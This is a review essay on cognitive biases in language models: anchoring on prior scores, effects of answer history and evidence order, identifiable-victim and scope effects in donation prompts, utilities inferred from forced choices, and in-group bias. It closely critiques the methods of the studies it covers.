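An earlier score for the same item can also influence a model's rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts, such as summaries and short stories, from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note presenting the text as a revision and giving its previous score, which was actually a random number below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and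 14 for GPT-4.1.

This looks like anchoring, in which a judgment moves toward a number seen beforehand, but the number itself may not be the main cause. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 without the note and a 4 with it, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The model may have inferred that the text had already failed once. On a summarization task, higher earlier scores did lead to higher ratings. Since every earlier score was below the passing mark, the study can't show whether a high one would raise ratings above their normal level.

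Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1: a warning to ignore earlier scores and a request for step-by-step analysis. Neither helped on the summarization task, where the note lowered ratings by 0.43 points under the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 with the request for analysis. The warning worked better in a second test, in which the model classified 219 marketing messages by whether they broke content rules. Under the ordinary prompt, showing the model a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. A warning that works for one kind of judgment may therefore fail for another, and leaving the old score out of the prompt is safer.

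### A model's own earlier answers

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a run of "yes" or "no" answers changes a model's next answer. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or balanced. Temkit had prepared these exchanges in advance, so the earlier answers weren't the models' own.

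In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer to an item with a history differed from its most common answer without one. Random variation probably explains only a small part of this, because repeated answers to the same prompt agreed about 96% of the time. Five earlier exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. By Temkit's standardized measure, history had about twice as much effect on items where the model's answers had been most mixed as on items where it had always answered the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly found that changed verdicts were concentrated in borderline cases.

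The direction of the effect is much less clear. Temkit concludes that answers moved toward the more common answer in the history, which would be assimilation. The average scores were −11.3 points after mostly "no" histories, −10.1 after balanced ones and +5.3 after mostly "yes" ones. In the paper's discussion, a negative score means a shift toward "no", but under its formula, a negative score after a mostly "no" history means *fewer* "no" answers. If the discussion is right, models said "yes" 16.6 points less often after mostly "no" histories than after mostly "yes" ones, but if the formula is right, they said it 6 points more often, which would be contrast.

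A follow-up on code review gives the formula some support. In GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, a history of mostly "no" answers made "Yes" more probable as the first word of the reply. However, the models may have learned from the earlier exchanges to begin with "yes" or "no", which could make both words more probable. The study is good evidence that history can change a verdict, but it doesn't establish in which direction.

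Temkit also had three small models judge 21 items in one conversation, so each model could see its own earlier answers. When the list ran from clearly good items to clearly bad ones, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this rise to the models' growing record of "no" answers, but the items were also getting worse, so an unbiased judge would have produced a similar rise.

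Repeated decisions can also look very different from single ones because the questions are worded differently. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which a person can spend money to reduce painful electric shocks to someone else. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, kept an average of £0.36 when they made one decision about the whole situation, but £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. The question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?" to how much to spend on this trial, and the second wording invites a compromise, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that models become more selfish over a series of choices. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 in every run of the trial-by-trial version, which looks more like a fixed rule than a response to its own earlier choices.

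### Evidence in a different order

A new conversation can't remove the influence of order within a single case, because the facts have to come in some order. People tend to give more weight to what they read last. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, participants punished a character more when the story ended with the intention to do harm than when it ended with the harmless outcome.

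*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with 120 Polish participants, including judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training. All of them read simplified versions of six real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The incriminating evidence came either before or after the exonerating evidence. In half of the trials, they also rated guilt between the two parts. The table shows the average final ratings.

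| | One rating, incriminating evidence first | One rating, incriminating evidence last | Two ratings, incriminating evidence first | Two ratings, incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. With one rating, the shift was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. With two ratings, it was 1.77, 1.80 and 0.60. The effect in GPT-4o was therefore about the same size as in people, with only weak evidence that it was larger, and the effect in GPT-5.2 was smaller. These figures are rough because the software assigned cases to conditions at random and the six cases differed greatly in how guilty the defendant seemed.

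The intermediate rating shows a model's earlier verdict affecting a later one, although both verdicts concern the same case. For people, giving this rating strengthened the influence of whatever evidence came last. For GPT-4o, it raised the final rating of guilt by 0.70 points when the incriminating evidence came first and by 1.27 when it came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may be anchoring on its first number. But a high first number can't fully explain the result, because the final rating also rose when the exonerating evidence came first, and the intermediate rating should have been low in that case.

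They also tested three versions of the instructions, which told the model to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. Asking for careful reasoning reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points and made no detectable difference to GPT-5.2's. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points. An order effect remained under every prompt. Since the model had to reply with only a number, these results don't show whether written reasoning would reduce the effect.

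A more dependable remedy is to average the ratings from both orders, as researchers do for the order of answer options. Neither side then benefits from being presented last, though the average may not be the right verdict.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given language models the experiment that established order effects in people, which presents the switch case and a harsher case in different orders. *Think Before You Lie* acknowledges that it did not test sequences of dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models' moral judgments are more sensitive than people's to the order and wording of questions.

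The closest substitute is a smaller experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided three clear-cut refund or claim cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. This suggests contrast, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26.8 points less often to 5.4 points more often, so the true effect could be zero. The difference may also be small because two effects partly cancelled out, assimilation to the model's own earlier decisions and contrast with the facts of those cases.

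A direct test would use perhaps 100 pairs of new dilemmas, each with one act that most people accept and one that most reject. The model would rate both acts in the same conversation, in each order, and each act alone in a new conversation, using Schwitzgebel and Cushman's seven-point scale. If it rated the widely accepted acts about a point more harshly when they came second, as people did with the switch case, it would reproduce the human effect, while a shift in the other direction would reverse that effect. People would need to judge the same pairs for comparison.

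Three further conditions would show what causes any shift:

- **The case without a verdict.** The model reads the harsher case but doesn't judge it. A shift would then have to come from the case itself.
- **A scripted verdict.** The conversation shows the model approving of an act that it would normally condemn. If its next rating becomes more lenient than after its real verdict, the earlier verdict matters as well as the case.
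- **An unrelated rating.** The model first gives a 6 to something with no moral content, such as how noisy a street is. If its next moral rating also moves toward 6, the cause is the number and has nothing to do with morality.

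## Donation and life-saving choices: named victims and large numbers

Psychologists usually study the identifiable victim effect by asking for donations, because an amount of money can show how much weight a person or model gives to someone in need, which a "yes" or "no" doesn't. The large replications found almost no effect in people, so people are now a poor benchmark for it. A model that gives more to a named child might be imitating the charity appeals in its training data rather than a general human tendency.

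### One child or a page of statistics

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 models versions of the classic donation experiments in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. The prompt for the basic test closely followed the one Small and colleagues gave to people. It told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole-dollar amount of that money to Save the Children. Some versions asked instead what a typical person should give, or what the model would advise.

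The model then read either a description of one child or statistics about hunger in four African countries. The child was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, or one of four similar children. One statistic was that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi.

On average, the models gave $4.06 for a named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a d of 0.223. Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect of 0.10 in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect*. The effect varied widely between models. The table shows the 14 instruction-tuned models and omits two base models. Its last two columns give the effect at each of the two temperatures Raiyan used.

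| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
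| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.53 |
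| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The dollar amounts are a better guide than d because the models' answers vary so little. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30 but gave only five cents less for the named child. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the widest gap, has a d of 1.55, well above the roughly 0.9 for Small and colleagues' participants. But its gap in dollars is slightly smaller than theirs, at $1.60 compared with $1.66. Its effect is still much larger than in the later replications with people, where the difference was close to zero.

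Raiyan suggests that models specialized in reasoning reverse the effect, citing GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also trained to reason before it answers, strongly favored the named child.

### What the $5 limit hides

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 every time. They may treat the two appeals alike, or they may have a preference that the $5 limit hides. With a budget of $100, a model with such a preference might give $100 for Rokia and $60 in response to the statistics. Without these two models, the pooled effect rises to 0.265. Raiyan concludes that the original figure is, if anything, too low, but excluding the two models may also exclude ones that are impartial.

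The limit may also have narrowed the gaps for Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite, which always gave $5 for the named child. But giving the same amount every time reduces the standard deviation, which inflates d. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.5 at temperature 0.7 gave $5 for every named child and $3 for every set of statistics, which leaves d undefined. Its place at the top of the table is also based on only 35 answers.

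### How firm the average is

GPT-5.2 favored the named child at temperature 0 and the statistics at 0.7, while GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. Raiyan suggests that these models' most probable answers differ in kind from those produced by random sampling. A simpler possible explanation is the small number of texts. At both temperatures, almost every model's average is an exact multiple of 20 cents, which is what five texts of each kind would produce if a model always gave the same whole-dollar answer to the same text. Repeating the prompts would then add almost no information, and a change from $3 to $5 on one text would shift a model's average by 40 cents, more than the pooled gap of 27 cents.

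The pooled figure is uncertain too. Raiyan's appendix splits all 3,726 answers in this experiment by temperature, and combining the two groups gives averages of about $3.55 for the named child and $3.38 for the statistics. That is a gap of 17 cents and a d of about 0.13, close to Lee and Feeley's average for people. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers with its headline result. Under the smaller figure, models still give more to the named child, but there is little support for the claim that models in general amplify the human effect.

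The two texts also differ in how much they tell donors about what their money will achieve. The one about Rokia promises that her life will improve "as a result of your financial gift" and lists what the charity will provide, including food and basic medical care, while the statistical text describes only the need. Part of the gap may therefore be a response to that promise rather than to the named victim. Small and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness.

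In another experiment, Raiyan placed a paragraph about the identifiable victim effect before the request. The first two versions used the original and reversed wordings of the lesson that Small and colleagues gave to people, and the third called the effect irrational and told the model to be consistent. The third version raised gifts overall, but the effect was similar under all three (d = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27). Every prompt contained one of these paragraphs, so the experiment shows only that their wording made little difference to the effect.

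### How much detail it takes

If a model favors named victims, its donations should be larger when the prompt includes a name. Raiyan tested this with six descriptions of a child who needed medical treatment. The first mentioned only someone in need. The next five added, in turn, an age, a gender, the name Rokia, her home in Bamako, and a full story that mentioned her braids, her younger brother and how little she weighed.

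Adding the age raised the average gift by 38 cents, more than any other step. The next three details lowered it, and it was $3.27 once the description included her name and city. The full story brought it back up to $3.62. So the name alone didn't produce a preference for the named child, and the advantage of the "named victim" in the basic test may come from the story told about her.

Raiyan proposes that a list of personal details makes a child seem like a database entry, while a story makes her seem like a person. The experiment doesn't test that explanation against simpler ones. Many people think children have a stronger claim to help, so learning that the person in need is seven years old gives them a reason to help. Raiyan acknowledges that the early steps add vulnerability as well as identity, and the full story also adds facts about how ill she is. A fairer test would hold the child's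 age and medical condition constant and add only details unrelated to need, such as a name or a favorite game.

### One child or eight

In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov found that identifying details raised people's contributions mainly when there was a single victim. Raiyan repeated their comparison of one sick child with eight, using four levels of detail. The table shows the average gifts at the lowest and highest levels.

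| | No identifying details | Full description | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.59 | $0.26 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.59 | $0.46 |

Details raised donations to the group at least as much as donations to the single child, so the models did not reproduce the human pattern. When given full descriptions, they gave almost the same amount for one child as for eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect", an extreme form of scope insensitivity.

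That reading depends on what the money buys. The prompt says the children may die without enough funding but doesn't give the cost of treatment. If treatment costs the same for each child, a dollar pays for the same amount of care whether one child is waiting or eight, so a donor with $5 has no reason to give more to the larger group. The human experiments avoided this problem by making the total cost the same for one child as for eight.

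The models' donations are harder to defend when no identifying details were given about the children. In that case, the models gave 20 cents less for eight children than for one, although a dollar would do at least as much good for the eight.

Raiyan also asked the models to rate their distress and sympathy. The distress ratings statistically accounted for 27% of the effect of identifying details on giving, and the sympathy ratings for 6%. Raiyan compares this to people, whose distress also predicts their giving better than their sympathy does. However, the models had to state the donation before the ratings, so the amount they had already written may have influenced the ratings.

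### From one victim to three million

Raiyan tested the effect of large numbers by describing 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing hunger in Mali. The average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. People show a similar pattern, known as *compassion fade*. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, links larger groups of victims to less help.

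The number of victims explained 6% of the variation in gifts across all the models, but a third of it for Llama 3 70B and none for Granite and Qwen3-235B. Some prompts added a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as a football stadium that 100,000 children would fill. This raised gifts for the two largest groups, but those gifts were still lower than gifts for one child.

The prompt changes only how many children are hungry, so giving the same amount in every case need not be an error. If $5 feeds one child for a week, it does so whether that child is the only hungry one or one of three million. According to Raiyan, a rational donor would give more as the number of victims grows, which would be true if the gift helped more people when more were in need. Granite and Qwen3-235B, whose gifts didn't depend on the number of victims, may have responded more sensibly than the models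 whose gifts changed.

The same argument counts against giving less as the number of victims grows. As *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* explains, being unable to help some people is no reason to give less to those who can be helped. A donor who gives $3.29 when one child is hungry and $2.38 when three million are seems to be making that mistake. The donor could have other reasons to give less, such as assuming that governments will respond to a large famine, but the prompts gave the models no information about that.

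Part of the drop may also be due to the wording. The plain version for one victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups had no names or ages. The comparison therefore changes the identifying detail as well as the number of children. In the experiment on detail, an age alone added 38 cents, a large share of the 91-cent drop. A cleaner test would leave Amara unnamed and include a condition in which the same gift saves 1, 10 or 100 children. If a model's gifts stayed flat in that condition, that would be much better evidence of scope insensitivity.

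### When the choice changes how many live

Other experiments do vary the number of lives that a decision saves. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. In some, the groups had different sizes, such as one person against two or against five. They scored each model by the extra lives it saved as a share of the extra lives it could have saved:

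$$\text{utility score} = \frac{\text{extra lives saved by choosing the larger group}}{\text{extra lives that could have been saved}}$$

A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5. The average was 0.64 when models gave their decision before their reasons, and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason also scored higher than comparable ordinary models in all six pairs that Samway and colleagues examined. The gain was large for a small Llama model, from 0.58 to 0.87, but small for DeepSeek, from 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.96 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

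These models clearly favored the larger group, though a score below 1 doesn't show that they neglected numbers. One dilemma was a choice between saving a doctor and saving five criminals, and a model that saved the doctor may have been considering who the people were. The score also combines choices involving two people with choices involving five, so it can't show whether the models gave more weight to five lives than to two.

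*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the numbers more widely, in dilemmas where acting would sacrifice some people to save others. The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ran from 1:10 to 10:1, and the characters' other features stayed neutral. When the dilemmas were in text, most models rarely acted if acting would sacrifice more people than it saved, and acted much more often if it would save more than it sacrificed. LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, acted about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and sacrifice one. When the dilemmas were shown as images, the ratio often had much less effect on the models' choices.

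So language models can respond strongly to numbers that describe what a decision achieves. This supports the more charitable reading of Raiyan's flat results, although the experiments used different models. The difference between text and images shows that a model can take numbers into account in one format and largely ignore them in another.

### Inferring the value of lives from forced choices

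A choice between saving one person and saving five shows which outcome a model ranks higher, but not by how much. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of such differences from many choices. Each prompt described two states of the world and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

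They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$, meaning a number for how strongly the language model favors it, and a variance $v_x$ for how much that number fluctuates between answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

where the function $\Phi$ turns $z$ into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time. Working backwards from the observed choices, the method finds the utilities that fit them best.

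For outcomes that come in quantities, such as numbers of lives saved, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities:

$$U(N) = a \ln(N) + b$$

The number $a$ determines how steeply value rises, and $b$ is the value of saving one life. Because the function is logarithmic, multiplying the number of lives saved by ten always adds the same amount of value. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, saving 10 lives has a value of 2.30, saving 100 has a value of 4.61, and saving 1,000 has a value of 6.91. Going from 10 to 100 saves 90 more people and going from 100 to 1,000 saves 900 more, but each step adds 2.30, so each additional person counts for a tenth as much on average in the second step.

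This is weaker than complete scope insensitivity, because more lives always have more value. But it has large consequences if the curve also applies to choices under uncertainty. Suppose one program is certain to save 100 people and another has an equal chance of saving 10 or 1,000. The second saves 505 people on average, but its average utility is (2.30 + 6.91) ÷ 2, or about 4.61, the same as the first program's. A decision-maker with this curve would have no preference between them, whereas one who valued every life equally would choose the second.

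### What the curve may be measuring

The logarithmic shape might reflect how reliably a model chooses rather than how much it values each life. When both outcomes are certain, any rule that favors more lives ranks 1,000 above 100 and 100 above 10, whether the curve is straight or bent. Researchers therefore have to infer the gaps in value from how inconsistently the model chooses. If it picks 100 lives over 10 about as reliably as it picks 1,000 over 100, the two gaps will look about equal. A person could choose in the same way and still believe that every life has the same value.

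Gambles like the one above would help separate these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles more generally and found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. This gives the distances between utilities some meaning beyond the ranking. However, the test covered a broad range of outcomes, including money, so it isn't direct evidence about numbers of lives.

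Selection also partly explains the curve's good fit. Before comparing categories, Mazeika and colleagues dropped any whose utilities strayed too far from a logarithmic curve. The categories they kept often fit very well, but the dropped ones may have followed a different curve.

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries, with and without a neutral option. When that option was available, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. A utility estimated from forced choices can therefore rest on distinctions the model would not make if it could answer neutrally. This result covers only nationality, and a model that is neutral between countries might still prefer saving 1,000 people to saving 100.

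In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether such utilities predict anything besides more forced choices. They estimated utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Three of their four sets of outcomes consisted of different numbers of lives saved in various groups. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices that were not used to fit them.

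The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing this promise. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. But entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged the model to do its best, so the models could have written better ones.

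One explanation is that a model's ranking of lives is only a pattern in how it answers comparison questions. Another is that models are trained to do a task equally well whoever benefits, which would be desirable in a translator. The promise did matter when the cause was plainly harmful. Entries written for such a cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore consequences. It does suggest that a logarithmic curve from forced choices may not describe how a model allocates aid.

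### Amounts rated alone and together

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested whether ratings of feelings also level off as amounts grow, using money rather than lives. Ten models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). For each model, Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power $\rho$. A $\rho$ of 1 gives a straight line, and smaller values mean that feelings rise more slowly than amounts.

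When the nine instruction-tuned models rated one amount per prompt, $\rho$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. A $\rho$ of 0.2 means that a prize ten times as large is valued only 1.6 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave prizes of up to £2 an average rating of about 38, which left little room to rate larger prizes higher. It rated those at about 50. The usual estimate of $\rho$ for people, which is based on their choices, is about 0.88.

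The curve nearly disappeared when models could compare the amounts. The values for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 were 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated each amount alone and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the amounts in one prompt. Most models' choices between gambles and sure payments also largely followed the average payout. Their ratings of feelings didn't reliably improve predictions of those choices.

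This matters for Raiyan's test because each of his prompts mentioned only one number of victims. A model that read about 100,000 hungry children had no smaller number for comparison. If it had seen several numbers at once, its gifts might have changed more with the number of victims. But diminishing sensitivity can't explain the whole pattern, because it would make gifts rise more and more slowly as the number grew, and the gifts in Raiyan's test fell. Nobody in Marks and Vollberg's study needed help, so their results may not extend to decisions about saving lives.

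### Rating victims as better people

Models may rate victims more favorably as well as give them more money. People tend to judge someone who has been wronged as more moral than an otherwise identical person who hasn't, which psychologists call the *virtuous victim effect*. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested for this effect in ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

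In the main story, a student named Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu averaged the ratings. All five models rated her higher when the classmate broke the iPad, by between 0.5 points for DeepSeek and 1.9 for Gemini. An earlier experiment on people had found a difference of 0.5.

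This looks more like a bias than a flat donation curve does, because Lucia acts the same way in both versions and her classmate's later actions are no evidence about her character. It is less certain that the models amplify the human effect, because people and models judged different texts. Liu adapted the story from the earlier experiment and changed details so that the models wouldn't recognize it. The comparison also uses only one pair of stories, with ten ratings of each version, so any quirk of that pair would affect all the ratings.

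Liu also used a more serious story, in which a woman named Alicia meets a man at a party. In one version nothing happens, in another he assaults her, and in a third he assaults her after she withdraws her earlier consent. People in the earlier research gave the victim less credit when she had first consented. The two ChatGPT models, the only ones that gave usable ratings of both assault versions, showed no such difference. Both rated Alicia at the maximum of 9.0 in each version, so the upper limit of the scale could have hidden a small difference. ChatGPT 5 Instant also gave her 9.0 when nothing happened, so its rating could not rise when she became a victim.

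## Forced choices between groups of people

A language model has no nationality, race or family, so it isn't obvious whom it would favor if it shared the human bias toward one's own group. Researchers have looked at three possibilities. A model might learn from its training texts to write more warmly about whichever group is "we" in a text. It might value some groups of people above others, no matter who is speaking. Or it might treat itself, its maker or AI systems in general as its own group.

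Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. A model that writes warmly about "us" may still treat a German patient and a Kenyan patient alike. A model that always chooses to save the Kenyan patient is biased, but the bias is in-group favoritism only if Kenyans are in some sense the model's own group.

### The "we" of the training text

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They kept 1,000 of each per model, and a separate program labeled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted it as in-group solidarity if the "We are" sentences were positive more often than the "They are" sentences, and as out-group hostility if the "They are" sentences were negative more often.

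Fifty-six of the models were given only the opening words "We are" or "They are", and 52 of these showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". The differences in percentages are smaller than these odds suggest. For example, if 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would make about 45% of "We are" sentences positive.

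For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. In these sentences, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%. So on average the models showed the human pattern somewhat more strongly, though most individual models did not differ detectably from the human figures.

Further training can change which group a language model treats as "we". Hu and colleagues trained 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by either US Republicans or US Democrats. The excess odds of a positive "We are" sentence rose from 86% to 361%, and those of a negative "They are" sentence rose from 83% to 550%. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats". After training on Democratic tweets, the same model compared "them" to despicable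 Trump supporters.

Hu and colleagues then retrained that model on edited sets of tweets. Removing either the positive sentences about "we" or the negative ones about "they" reduced both biases. Removing both brought the biases back to about their original level or lower and almost eliminated solidarity.

These results show a lot about the tone of the text that models produce, but little about their moral judgments, because nobody in the experiment is choosing between people in equal positions. On the web, organizations often begin descriptions of themselves with "We are", and one GPT-2 model continued that phrase with praise for "a group of talented young people". "They are" can refer to anyone or anything. A writer who used both phrases in the ordinary way would show the same gap in tone without treating any outsider unfairly.

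The pattern also appears in real conversations. In two public collections of chats, models' "We are" sentences had 80% higher odds of being positive than their "They are" sentences, which had 57% higher odds of being negative. For users' sentences, the figures were 86% and 158%. But people often ask chatbots to draft letters and announcements, so the "we" in a model's sentence may refer to the user's group.

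In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Written Mandarin has separate words for a female "they" and a male or mixed one. In the base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 10% to 30% higher with the female form. Most of the instruction-tuned models showed no such difference, but for Qwen3-8B the odds were about 50% higher. The version published in 2026 also reports more toxicity with the female form in several models.

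When Liu and colleagues named particular groups in the prompt, as in "As old men, we believe", a Qwen3-8B model favored "we" for most kinds of group but did the opposite for ethnic groups. They suspect that safety training discourages negative statements about some sensitive categories but not others.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) looked for the asymmetry inside GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Altering the internal connections that contributed most to the asymmetry reduced it but also damaged the models' general language ability. One would expect this if warmth toward "us" is part of how a model has learned to continue text, rather than a separate attitude.

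### Whom a model saves

Choosing whom to rescue is much closer to making a moral judgment. The Moral Machine studies of 2024 seemed to show that language models prefer some kinds of people over others, but in Oh and Demberg's retest, many of these preferences changed with the layout of the prompt.

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) gave four dilemmas to nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Two dilemmas were about whom to help, by offering the only free seat in a car on a snowy night or in a boat at sea. The other two were about whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a sinking hot-air balloon or by steering a car with failed brakes. The prompts described each person only by one or two features, such as age, skin color or style of dress.

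The study collected 50,400 answers from only 112 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. The models tended to favor people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled, and to disfavor people described as luxuriously dressed, "yellow", unpleasant-looking or non-disabled.

The order of the options might explain much of this. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the prompts. Their list of features puts "modest", "Black" and "good-looking" first in their categories, and "luxury", "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" last. The one set of paired features they print as an example follows that order. If the other prompts did too, a model that usually helped the first person mentioned would appear to have all three preferences.

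The harmful dilemmas fit this suspicion. In the car dilemma, the models mainly chose to hit the modestly dressed person and the eight-year-old, who come first in their lists. In the balloon dilemma, they mainly chose to throw out the luxuriously dressed person and the 70-year-old, who come last. A preference for one list position that changes with the question would produce this pattern, while it is hard to think of a moral view that favors a child over an old person in a balloon but an old person over a child on a road.

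Disability is the exception, because the models favored the disabled person even though "non-disabled" comes first in the list. This is probably because someone with a disability may find it harder to walk home through snow or stay afloat, so the two people aren't in equal danger.

Another problem is that Xu and colleagues calculated preferences only from answers that made a choice, and the models most often avoided choosing when the people differed in gender, color or race. A model that declined 45 times out of 50 and picked the Black person the other five times would count as favoring Black people 100% of the time.

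They also conclude that open models favor marginalized groups more than closed models do, and that closed models tend to favor mainstream groups. Part of the evidence is closed models' "preference" for masculine people in the harmful dilemmas. But the score measures how often a model picks someone, and in those dilemmas the person it picks gets hit or thrown out. The result may mean that closed models harmed masculine people more often.

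Since the study has no human participants either, it can't show whether the models reproduce a human bias. It shows that models will sort people by looks and color when a prompt gives no other information, but establishing which looks and colors they prefer would require testing the options in every order.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of their options, inferred utilities from the forced choices, and used those utilities to compare countries. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. By their calculation, it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

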